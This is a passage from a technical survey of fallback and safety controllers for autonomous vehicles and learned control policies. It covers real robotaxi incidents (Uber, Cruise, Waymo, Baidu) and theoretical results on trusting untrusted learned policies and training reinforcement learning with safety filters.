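The car had a second conservative controller, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to follow if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's stated upper limit for avoiding or softening a collision with a pedestrian was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the system would have started braking.

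Neither automatic response was available, so avoiding the crash depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down about 6 s before the crash and looked up about 1 s before it. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Their interventions had probably been compensating for the software's weakness in handling such pedestrians, much as the built-in rules of Motional's car compensated for its planner near the cyclist.

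When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had removed the pause, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It had also solved the radar conflict, so Volvo's system stayed on, and it had put two people in each car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

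The Tempe crash showed that a takeover may not be allowed even after the software recognises the danger. The designers of Auto GCAS also put a high priority on avoiding needless takeovers, but their system still pulls the aircraft up at the last moment, whereas Uber's relied on a person to respond. The driving software was no better safeguard, because it had tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path.

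### Where a driverless car should stop

A driverless car needs a safe state to enter when it cannot continue, which regulators call the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

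Stopping in the lane requires very little information about the car's surroundings, but other vehicles may run into the stopped car. Pulling over avoids that danger, but the car has to keep moving, so it depends on the sensors and software that may have just gone wrong.

The law leaves much of this choice to the manufacturer. California's Vehicle Code requires an autonomous car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology fails and nobody takes control. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a permit. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service and requires a plan for protecting riders. It also counts *stoppage events*, in which a car stands still for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. The commission counts these stops even when stopping was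 the cautious thing for the car to do.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed and concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting the woman, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

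At that point the car was in a minimal risk condition, and its safest option was to stay there. Instead it moved forward again at 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. At that speed, 20 feet takes about two seconds, so nobody watching remotely could have stopped the car in time.

The software had classified the impact as a side collision, although the woman had been in front of the car. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side collision, because a damaged car standing in traffic can cause a second crash. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but Fox Business reports that the software detected them only briefly and did not track her. Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

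This incident violated the assumption that the fallback sees the scene correctly. The car recognised that it had been in a collision and switched to a cautious manoeuvre, but it chose that manoeuvre using a false description of the scene. A formally verified pull-over would have failed in the same way, because the proof would have applied to a road with nobody under the car.

One remedy is to require more certainty about the car's surroundings before it moves than before it stays put. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car, D the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of blocking the lane. Moving is justified only if p × D is less than B. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay put unless p is below 1 in 10,000. If the software wrongly reports a side collision 1% of the time, and one in 50 of those errors leaves a person under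 the car, p is 1 in 5,000. That is twice the limit, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time is not accurate enough for this decision. On a railway crossing, B would be much larger and moving could be justified.

Cruise called the first impact unavoidable but acknowledged that the car had misjudged it as a side impact before pulling forward. It also apologised for its conduct afterwards. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging to regulators but did not mention the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems kept some of them from seeing it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed these meetings and found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness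 during crises* (2026) reports that regulators revoked Cruise's permit, which eventually led the company to stop operating.

The better response to the crash was a more cautious one, to stay still. A car that resumed its trip would also have dragged the woman, possibly further and faster, so the crash is not a reason to let the normal driving software continue.

### San Francisco, 2025: waiting for confirmation in a power cut

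On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits at the junction for an answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission. Its cars detected some dark signals as early as noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers began to arrive late. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most areas.

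The delay affected the city's emergency services. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 pm that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of Fast Company's review of city records.

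Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds, or about two per car. (The SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis apparently mistakes stops for cars.) After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the car after the rest, at least 63 times. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made most of the crossings without one.

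The trouble came from the number of requests arriving at once. Suppose ten remote workers are available and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, a car rarely waits long. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After 12 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request will take six minutes to reach the front of the queue. The waiting cars also hold up traffic, which may cause other cars to request help.

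Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). It had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut, so even with all 70 on duty, there would be one assistant for roughly every 36 cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio.

Average performance can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each is stuck 1% of the time. If the cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, about eight are stuck at any moment, and almost never more than 20. If a shared cause stops them all during the same 1% of the time, the average is still eight, but at any moment either none or all 800 are stuck. Testing one car at a time would give the same result for both fleets.

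This time, the failed assumption was that a stop that is safe for one car stays safe when many cars stop together. One car waiting 20 seconds at a junction is a minor nuisance, but dozens waiting for minutes can block ambulances and fire engines, which are needed more during a power cut.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative refused on 9 January to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The company disclosed the figures three weeks later, and at the March hearing it apologised for the disruption. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and was now adapting them to the fleet's current size.

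Waymo has made two main technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, which lets the cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests. The alert has little downside, but the second change moves the threshold of a switching rule, which reduces needless waiting but also removes a human check from some crossings. How much this reduces safety depends on how often a remote worker would have told the car to wait, a figure missing from Waymo's account of the power cut.

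The human check can also fail. Blasting News describes an NTSB finding that a remote assistant told a Waymo car to proceed past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. This error and the power cut are reasons to improve the confirmation system, but the power cut does not show that cars would have been safer without it. Nobody ran that comparison, and a car that drives through a dark junction without waiting for confirmation can hit someone.

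### Larger and later stoppages in 2026

A more complete failure followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At around 8:57 pm, police began receiving reports that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service had stopped on the roads (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, 2026, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police said that nobody was hurt.

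Police attributed the stoppage to a system failure and were still investigating its cause. Baidu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A July commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. The commentary's explanation is not an official finding, but it would explain why the cars stopped together. Stopping may be acceptable when one car loses its connection, but if the cloud service fails, the same rule stops the whole fleet wherever the cars are, including on elevated roads.

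The San Francisco cars had stayed in contact, but too few people were available to answer them. In both cities, the fallback depended on something the cars shared. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard was completed in June 2026. According to the same commentary, it requires a car to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails. A remote worker could therefore not be the final safeguard, and the onboard software would have to do more. Apollo Go's service resumed in three districts of Wuhan at the beginning of August, about four months after the stoppage (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)).

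San Francisco had smaller stoppages later in the year. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July, some for so long that their batteries ran flat. A stopped car is therefore not in a stable state indefinitely, since it may be unable to move when the road clears. Waymo said it was taking the incident seriously and working to improve. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the mayor raised the matter with the state.

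Waymo acted earlier during the floods of 18 November. It tracked the approaching storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 am. At least two cars still stalled, one of them blocking a flooded junction (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Withdrawing cars before they get into trouble is a takeover with a large margin, applied to the whole fleet. It prevents every trip that the cars could have completed safely, and it works only for dangers that can be forecast, so it would not help with an earthquake.

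Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the power cut that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail. Extra staff would help with a surge of requests like the one in San Francisco, but not with a lost connection.

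California has so far relied mostly on Waymo's own plans. In May 2026, the state asked the company to explain how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved Waymo's expansion to more of Northern and Southern California. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which cited the December power cut and feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks. Commission staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review because the DMV decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

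## Linear control with an untrusted learned policy: guaranteed bounds

Uber's engineers could not calculate how much harm a one-second delay in braking might cause, because no equation describes a city street. For some simpler machines that do follow known equations, researchers have proved theorems about the benefits and risks of letting a controller rely on a learned component. Tongxin Li led much of this work, with overlapping teams.

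The usual setting is *linear quadratic control*. The state x of the machine changes at each step according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ

where u is the controller's action, w is a disturbance such as wind, and A and B are fixed matrices. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, so doubling an error or an action quadruples its cost. With no information about future disturbances, the standard choice is the *linear quadratic regulator*, u = −Kx, where K follows from A, B and the cost weights Q and R. The regulator is the conservative controller here.

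*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds a learned source that forecasts every disturbance before the run begins. The forecasts may be excellent or worthless, and the controller has no information about their accuracy.

They measure performance by the *competitive ratio*, which is the controller's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with perfect hindsight. A method's *consistency* is its worst ratio when the forecasts are perfect, and its *robustness* is its worst ratio over all possible forecasts. Both are at least 1, and lower is better. Both are worst-case measures rather than averages over many runs, because even consistency covers the least favorable disturbances. Consistency still indicates how much of a good forecast's value the method keeps.

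### How much to trust a forecast

The method uses a *trust parameter* λ between 0 and 1:

u = −Kx − λ × (correction for the forecast disturbances)

The controller acts as if the forecasts were certain to be right when λ = 1, and it is the plain regulator when λ = 0.

Suppose a boat is trying to hold its position while a steady current moves it 1 m per step. Let x be its distance from that position, u the distance its motor moves it in a step, and x² + 2u² the cost per step. The best value of K is 1/2, and the correction for a steady current equals the forecast drift. With no forecast, the boat settles 2 m downstream, where the motor balances the current by moving the boat 1 m per step, at a cost of 2² + 2 × 1² = 6 per step. With hindsight, the boat would stay in place at a cost of 2 per step, so the ratio is 3. The table gives the long-run ratio for three values of λ.

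| λ | Perfect forecast | Forecast in the wrong direction | Wrong direction and ten times too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 73 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 243 |

Consistency and robustness cover every possible current, so the table shows only examples of each. Partial trust does well here because costs are quadratic. Compared with no trust, λ = 0.5 gives three quarters of the benefit of a perfect forecast (1.5 out of 2) but only about two fifths of the harm of a reversed one (2.5 out of 6).

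For any linear machine of this kind, Li and colleagues prove that

competitive ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ × min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT }

Here ε is the forecast error, weighted by its effect on the machine, OPT is the best cost in hindsight, and W measures the size of the forecasts. H and C depend on the machine. The first expression in the braces is smaller when forecasts are good, and the second limits the damage when they are bad. The second expression rises with W for any λ above zero, as in the last column of the table, so only λ = 0 gives a limit that does not depend on the forecasts.

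### A switch that looks ideal by definition

Li and colleagues also analyse a switching rule that relies fully on the forecasts until their accumulated error passes a threshold, then stops using them for the rest of the run. With a small enough threshold, this rule has a consistency of 1, and over long runs its robustness approaches that of the best controller that uses no forecasts. By these two measures, the rule seems to avoid the trade-off.

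The proof requires an arbitrarily small threshold, which can cause needless takeovers. If the forecast for the boat is 1% too low, trusting it fully gives a ratio of 1.0002. The switch would instead take over almost at once and, with the regulator as its fallback, raise the ratio to 3. Neither measure reflects this, because consistency covers only perfect forecasts and robustness only the worst ones. Li and colleagues therefore went on to prove bounds for every level of error.

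### Learning the trust parameter during the run

The best λ depends on how good the forecasts are, so Li and colleagues let the controller estimate it from past errors. At each step, it chooses the λ that would have made the scaled forecasts fit the observed disturbances best. For the boat, this is approximately

λ = Σ (forecast × actual drift) / Σ (forecast²)

If every forecast is twice the true drift, λ settles at 0.5 and the scaled forecast is exactly right. If every forecast points the wrong way, the formula gives −1. The theorem requires λ to stay between 0 and 1, so the nearest permitted value is zero, which is the plain regulator. The bound for this self-tuning method is

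competitive ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ε/(OPT + Cε) + O(V²/OPT)

where V measures how much the disturbances and forecasts vary during the run. As the error ε grows, the middle term levels off at 2‖H‖/C instead of rising without limit. In steady conditions, the controller can therefore use good forecasts and still have a limit on the harm from bad ones.

The last term matters when a good forecaster suddenly fails. Suppose the boat receives 1,000 accurate forecasts and then only reversed ones. After 100 reversed forecasts, λ is still about 900/1,100 = 0.82, a value at which the long-run ratio would be 7.6. λ reaches zero only after about 1,000 reversed forecasts. A good record therefore slows the response to a distribution shift, and the bound gives little protection during that delay.

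Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot following an unknown path and on a battery-backed charging station for electric cars, partly with real charging data. In both tests, self-tuning performed close to the best fixed λ at each level of error. Self-tuning also came close to the best fixed settings when they balanced a pole on a cart using a linear model of the nonlinear system. For the first two tests, they reported the worst of several random runs, which is milder than the worst case in the theorem.

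### When averaging two controllers fails

Few machines are exactly linear. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the disturbance w with an unknown function f(x, u) for the linear model's error. The learned component is now a complete policy, such as a neural network.

Giving the learned action a fixed weight λ and the regulator's action weight 1 − λ can produce an unstable mixture even when each controller is stable alone, as in the two-matrix example among the laboratory systems. Li and colleagues prove that for almost any linear controller and any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second linear controller that is stable alone but makes the mixture unstable. The proof covers machines with at least two state variables and an equal number of independent actions. An engineer who cannot inspect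 a neural network cannot rule out that training has produced such a controller, though the theorem does not show that this is likely.

This problem did not arise with the boat because the forecasts did not affect its position feedback, −x/2, which was the same at every λ. A bad forecast could push the boat further away but could not make it unstable. A learned policy whose output depends on the state changes the feedback.

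The 2022 remedy shifts control gradually from the learned policy to the regulator and never shifts it back. The learned policy's weight starts at 1 and drops by at least a fixed amount per step, or faster if the data favour the regulator, until it reaches zero or the machine reaches its target state.

Li and colleagues prove that the machine then always settles, provided that f is small enough. For a machine like the boat, this means that the unmodelled effects may change by at most a third as much as the state and action do. But the state can grow a great deal before the weight reaches zero. The bound on this growth is μ to the power t₀, apart from a constant factor, where t₀ is the number of steps taken by then and μ rises with the error of the learned policy. With μ = 1.2 and t₀ = 20, the machine could be 38 times as far from its target as when it started, by which point a pole that began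 one degree off vertical would already have fallen over.

The guarantee on the competitive ratio is also weaker than in the linear case, because it holds only if the learned policy is close to optimal. With a poor policy, the theorem guarantees only that the machine eventually settles.

### Car charging before and after the pandemic

The adaptive mixture, with its falling weight, was tested in simulation on a pole-balancing task, using four neural controllers that other researchers had trained. The regulator used a crude model in which the pole and cart had twice their true mass. When the pole started far from vertical, two of the neural controllers became unstable, but the adaptive mixture still stabilised the pole.

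Their second test used records from a real charging garage to simulate five chargers. They trained the learned policy by reinforcement learning on data from May to August 2019, before the pandemic changed when people charged their cars. The table gives the average total reward.

| Test period | Learned policy alone | Adaptive mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,601.9 | 1,489.3 | −7.0% |
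| February to May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +9.7% |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540.3 | 1,951.2 | +26.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the rewards in the first period as matching, but the mixture lost 7% because its protection lowers the reward in familiar conditions. If a charging operator expected only conditions like those of 2019 and 2021, the mixture would raise the average reward once conditions like those of 2021 made up more than about 22% of the time. With early 2020 in place of 2021, the share would have to exceed about 60%, because the mixture gained less in that period.

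The averages do not include one for the regulator alone, which might have done even better in 2021. The team acknowledges that the charging problem also violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Like the video-streaming experiments under distribution shift, the results are evidence that the method can work outside the conditions covered by the theory.

### Black-box advice

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to *Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends, possibly at random, on the current state and action. Such processes can describe many nonlinear machines. The paper replaces the competitive ratio with the *ratio of expectations*, a policy's expected cost divided by the lowest achievable expected cost.

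Two quantities appear in the results. ROB is an upper limit on the conservative controller's ratio of expectations in the worst case. The *diameter* of the action space, γ, is the size of the largest permitted action. (It is unrelated to the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning.)

Their method, called PROP, starts from the conservative controller's action and moves towards the learned policy's action, but no further than a set radius. In the *black-box* version, the learned policy supplies only an action, and the radius is λ times the distance between the two actions. If the conservative controller would set the boat's motor to −1, the learned policy would set it to −3, and λ is 0.25, then PROP sets it to −1.5. Li and colleagues prove that this version is

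(1 + O((1 − λ)γ))-consistent and (ROB + O(λγ))-robust

The O means "at most a constant times". If both constants were 1, with γ = 1 and ROB = 3, then λ = 0.25 would give limits of 1.75 for consistency and 3.25 for robustness. Raising λ to 0.75 would change them to 1.25 and 3.75, lowering the consistency limit by as much as it raises the robustness limit.

The *black-box impossibility result* shows that a better proof could not remove this trade-off. PROP cannot be both (1 + o((1 − λ)γ))-consistent and (ROB + o(λγ))-robust for any λ, where o denotes a strictly smaller order. Because λ is fixed, PROP departs from the learned policy at every step even when that policy is perfect, and still partly follows it when it is terrible.

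The impossibility result applies only to this procedure. A black-box method that adjusted λ based on observed costs might do better. Li and colleagues leave more general methods to future work.

### What value estimates add

Many policies trained by reinforcement learning also contain an estimate, Q(x, u), of the total future cost of taking action u in state x. In the *grey-box* version of PROP, the controller can see these estimates and check them as the run proceeds. After each step it calculates

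δ = cost of the last step + lowest estimated future cost now − previous estimate

Suppose the previous estimate was 20 and the step cost was 3. If the new estimate is 17, the two estimates agree and δ is 0. If the new estimate is 22, it is 5 worse than the previous estimate implied, so δ is 5.

The radius at each step is the distance between the two proposed actions minus a constant times the sum of all δ so far, and never less than zero. With a constant of 0.1 and actions 2 units apart, a single δ of 5 reduces the radius from 2 to 1.5, and a total of 20 reduces it to zero, which gives the conservative controller full control. If later steps go better than expected, the sum falls and the learned policy regains influence. ACoFi similarly adjusts its threshold when a safety network proves too optimistic.

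Li and colleagues prove that, with a suitable constant, this version is 1-consistent and (ROB + o(1))-robust, where the o(1) term vanishes as the run gets longer. A perfect learned policy therefore loses no performance, and a bad one adds almost nothing to the conservative controller's worst case over a long run. The improvement depends on having value estimates to check, and a planner trained only to copy human drivers, like SafetyNet's, may not contain any.

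### Using a learned controller only after certification

In all these methods, the designers know at least an approximate model of the machine or have a controller with a proven worst-case limit. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) studies a machine with several *modes*, each linear but with its own unknown A and B. An outside source names the next mode only once the machine has entered the current one. The algorithm chooses the controller and how long to stay in each mode. The motivating example is a patient moving between treatments, where changing drugs too soon could cause an unstable condition such as high blood pressure.

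On entering a mode, the algorithm checks whether it has enough data from earlier visits to certify a learned controller. At the setting with the best bound, the test is

n + c ≥ (log(2dt/δ))⁴

where n is the number of steps spent in that mode so far, t is the total number of steps, d is the number of state variables, c is a constant, and δ now sets the accepted probability of failure. If the test succeeds, the learned controller stabilises the mode with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Otherwise the algorithm uses a controller already known to stabilise it. The choice stands until the machine leaves the mode, so no takeover can happen partway through a stay, as it can in Simplex.

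The algorithm also calculates the shortest safe stay from its estimates:

steps = ln(ρχ/α) / (−ln(1 − η)), or 1 if that is larger

Here η is the smallest fraction by which a measure of the state shrinks per step, and α limits how much of the earlier deviation may remain at the next switch. ρ and χ measure how unevenly deviations in different directions contribute to cost, ρ for the current controller and χ for the next. With ρ = χ = 4, α = 0.5 and η = 0.2, the machine must stay with the current controller for 16 steps.

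*Regret* is the algorithm's total cost minus that of a benchmark that knows the dynamics of every mode but, like the algorithm, learns the sequence one mode at a time. With high probability, the expected regret is at most of order

n_m log(n_s/δ) + M log⁵(n_s/δ) + M^(1/4) n_s^(3/4) log²(n_s/δ)

where M is the number of modes and n_s the number of switches. The last term grows more slowly than the number of switches. Leaving logarithms aside, 16 times as many switches would halve its contribution per switch.

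The less favourable first term counts the n_m *malignant* switches, which are all switches except those to a mode whose cost matrix is no larger in any direction. If a machine alternates between two modes with different cost matrices, at least one of every two consecutive switches is malignant, because a switch and its reverse cannot both be improvements. The first term then grows at least in proportion to the number of switches, so the bound does not show that regret per switch tends to zero.

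Reverting to the known controller probably accounts for the second term. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues show that the algorithm uses this controller for at most about M log⁴ steps in total. With four state variables, stays of up to ten steps, δ = 0.01 and a million switches, the cap is about 270,000 steps per mode. Making the number of switches a million times larger raises the cap less than sevenfold. The bound is therefore reassuring for very long runs, but it allows heavy use of the known controller early on.

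A known controller can also lengthen the required stay in the current mode even before it is used. If it doubles χ in the example, the machine must stay in that mode for 19 steps instead of 16. To keep learning, the algorithm also adds small random variations to the actions of whichever controller is in use, which lowers performance somewhat.

### A bounded cost can still include a crash

Suppose there are rocks 5 m from where the boat should be. One controller keeps the boat 2 m out of place for 100 steps, which adds 100 × 2² = 400 to the cost. Another holds it perfectly for 99 steps and lets it drift 20 m on the remaining step, which adds 20² = 400. Ignoring the motor's cost, the totals are equal, but the boat hits the rocks only under the second controller.

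A competitive ratio also allows larger errors in harsher conditions, because the best possible cost rises too. If the current strengthens from 1 to 5 m per step, the regulator's ratio stays at 3, but the boat now settles 10 m away.

Some theorems limit the state directly. For linear machines with a suitable conservative controller, Li and colleagues prove that PROP keeps the state within a fixed distance of its target if the radius is capped. For a boat that starts at its target in a current of up to 1 m per step, with a radius of at most R, that distance is 2(1 + R) metres. A cap of 1 m gives a distance of 4 m, which guarantees that the boat avoids rocks 5 m away but not rocks 3 m away. To keep the boat within 3 m, the designer would have to cap the radius at 0.5 m, however good the learned policy seemed. The "safety" in the 2026 algorithm is looser because it concerns the expected size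 of the state at each switch, not whether the machine ever enters a forbidden region.

The 2023 proof for general Markov decision processes largely excludes crashes by assumption. It requires that, under the conservative controller, two runs that start slightly apart stay close and the total effect of their initial difference is limited. Two boats that start slightly apart violate this condition if one hits a rock and the other just misses it.

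The guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the equations. The 2021 method needs the exact A and B, the 2022 method allows only small departures from them, and the 2026 algorithm needs an initial estimate close to the truth. If a wiring fault reverses the boat's motor, the regulator's command of −x/2 pushes the boat away from its position, and its distance grows by half at every step even without a current. Setting λ to zero cannot help, because the fault is in the conservative controller's model. The linear problem also does not limit the size of an action. A real motor that can push at most 1 m per step could never bring the boat back against a current of 1 m per step.

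## Training a policy with the safety override switched on

In their work on linear control, Li and colleagues treated the learned policy as finished and limited the harm it could do. Engineers who control the training can also leave the override on while the policy learns. The policy can then learn to earn reward without triggering takeovers, and a sound override also prevents accidents during training.

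*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, a policy trained with an override performs as well as the best policy that never fails. Many researchers have assumed that an override limits a policy's performance even when the policy is trained with it.

### A theorem that separates safety from performance

Oh and colleagues start from a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, which has the usual states, actions and rewards, plus a set of failure states that the machine must avoid forever with probability 1. The more common *constrained* version only limits the average penalty for failures, so it permits catastrophes if they are rare enough.

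The *largest safe set* contains every state from which some policy is guaranteed to avoid failure. It is the recoverable set of the best possible conservative controller. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in this set. A *perfect filter* carries out every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

The *filtered decision process* treats this filter as part of the environment, like a wall that the machine cannot drive through. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes a in state s, the reward becomes

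r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

and the next state also depends on φ(s, a) instead of a. An ordinary reinforcement learning program can train in this process without any information about the filter.

The theorem has three parts. During training, the machine never leaves the largest safe set, whatever the policy proposes. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered process. Finally, a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process is also within ε of the return of the best policy that never fails, as long as the same filter stays on when the policy is deployed.

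The last part holds because the filter leaves every safe choice available. Suppose a robot can go left, for an expected return of 5, go right, for 8, or go forward and fall down a shaft. The best safe policy goes right. In the filtered process, the robot may also propose going forward, but the filter changes that to a safe action, such as going left, so the best available return is still 8. Since this is true in every state, the best return satisfies the same equations in both processes. With discounting, those equations have only one solution, so the best return is the same in both.

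### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a public set of simulated problems. In Goal, a small car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In Circle, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the wall.

The car's observations have at least 40 dimensions, far too many to calculate the largest safe set exactly. Two filters were therefore built from a trained fallback policy and a network trained to estimate safety. The *value filter* relies on the network's estimate. The *rollout filter* simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car comes safely to a stop.

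With the rollout filter, the car had no violations during training in either task, with any of five random seeds. The value filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. These were soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with runs that ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the average cost of violations.

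In Goal, both filtered policies reached about the same final return as SAC. CPO got a much lower return in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. In Circle, the policy trained with the rollout filter got a clearly higher return than the others. A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, because SAC could in principle have learned the same safe driving. SAC must therefore have stopped improving before it reached that return, and the filter helped by keeping training away from crashes.

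The violation counts leave out the fallback policy's training, which took two million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. Learning the filter could be the dangerous step for a machine without a good simulator.

### What an imperfect filter costs

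Real filters also reject some safe actions because they cannot verify them, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and training the policy cannot make those actions available.

Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting. A short route takes 10 steps and is safe, but an over-cautious filter blocks the route because it cannot verify one narrow passage. The other route takes 16 steps. With a perfect filter, training can reach a return of −10. With the over-cautious filter, the best possible return is −16, and no amount of further training can recover the difference of 6. The theorem therefore gives engineers a reason to work on a more permissive filter before they train for longer.

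The theorem also compares the trained policy only with policies that never fail. Suppose a third route takes 7 steps but ends in a crash once in 1,000 trips. A policy trained without the filter would score higher on average by using that route, unless the penalty for a crash were more than 3,000 points. A perfect filter blocks the route whatever the penalty. So even a perfect filter can lower the average, though a designer who installs one has usually accepted that loss.

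The largest safe set must also exist, and the machine must start inside it. If a gust of wind could be of any strength, however improbable, no action would be safe with probability 1, so designers have to assume a maximum gust strength. The theorem assumes that the machine and its surroundings behave the same way throughout, which rules out distribution shift.

Finally, the result describes what happens with unlimited learning, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. A filter can slow learning by hiding differences between unsafe actions. If it caps a steering angle at 10 degrees, proposals of 11 and 40 degrees lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the learner gets no sign that 11 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The problem is worse with a switch, because every rejected action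 in a given state leads to the same backup command.

### An experiment with 880 policies

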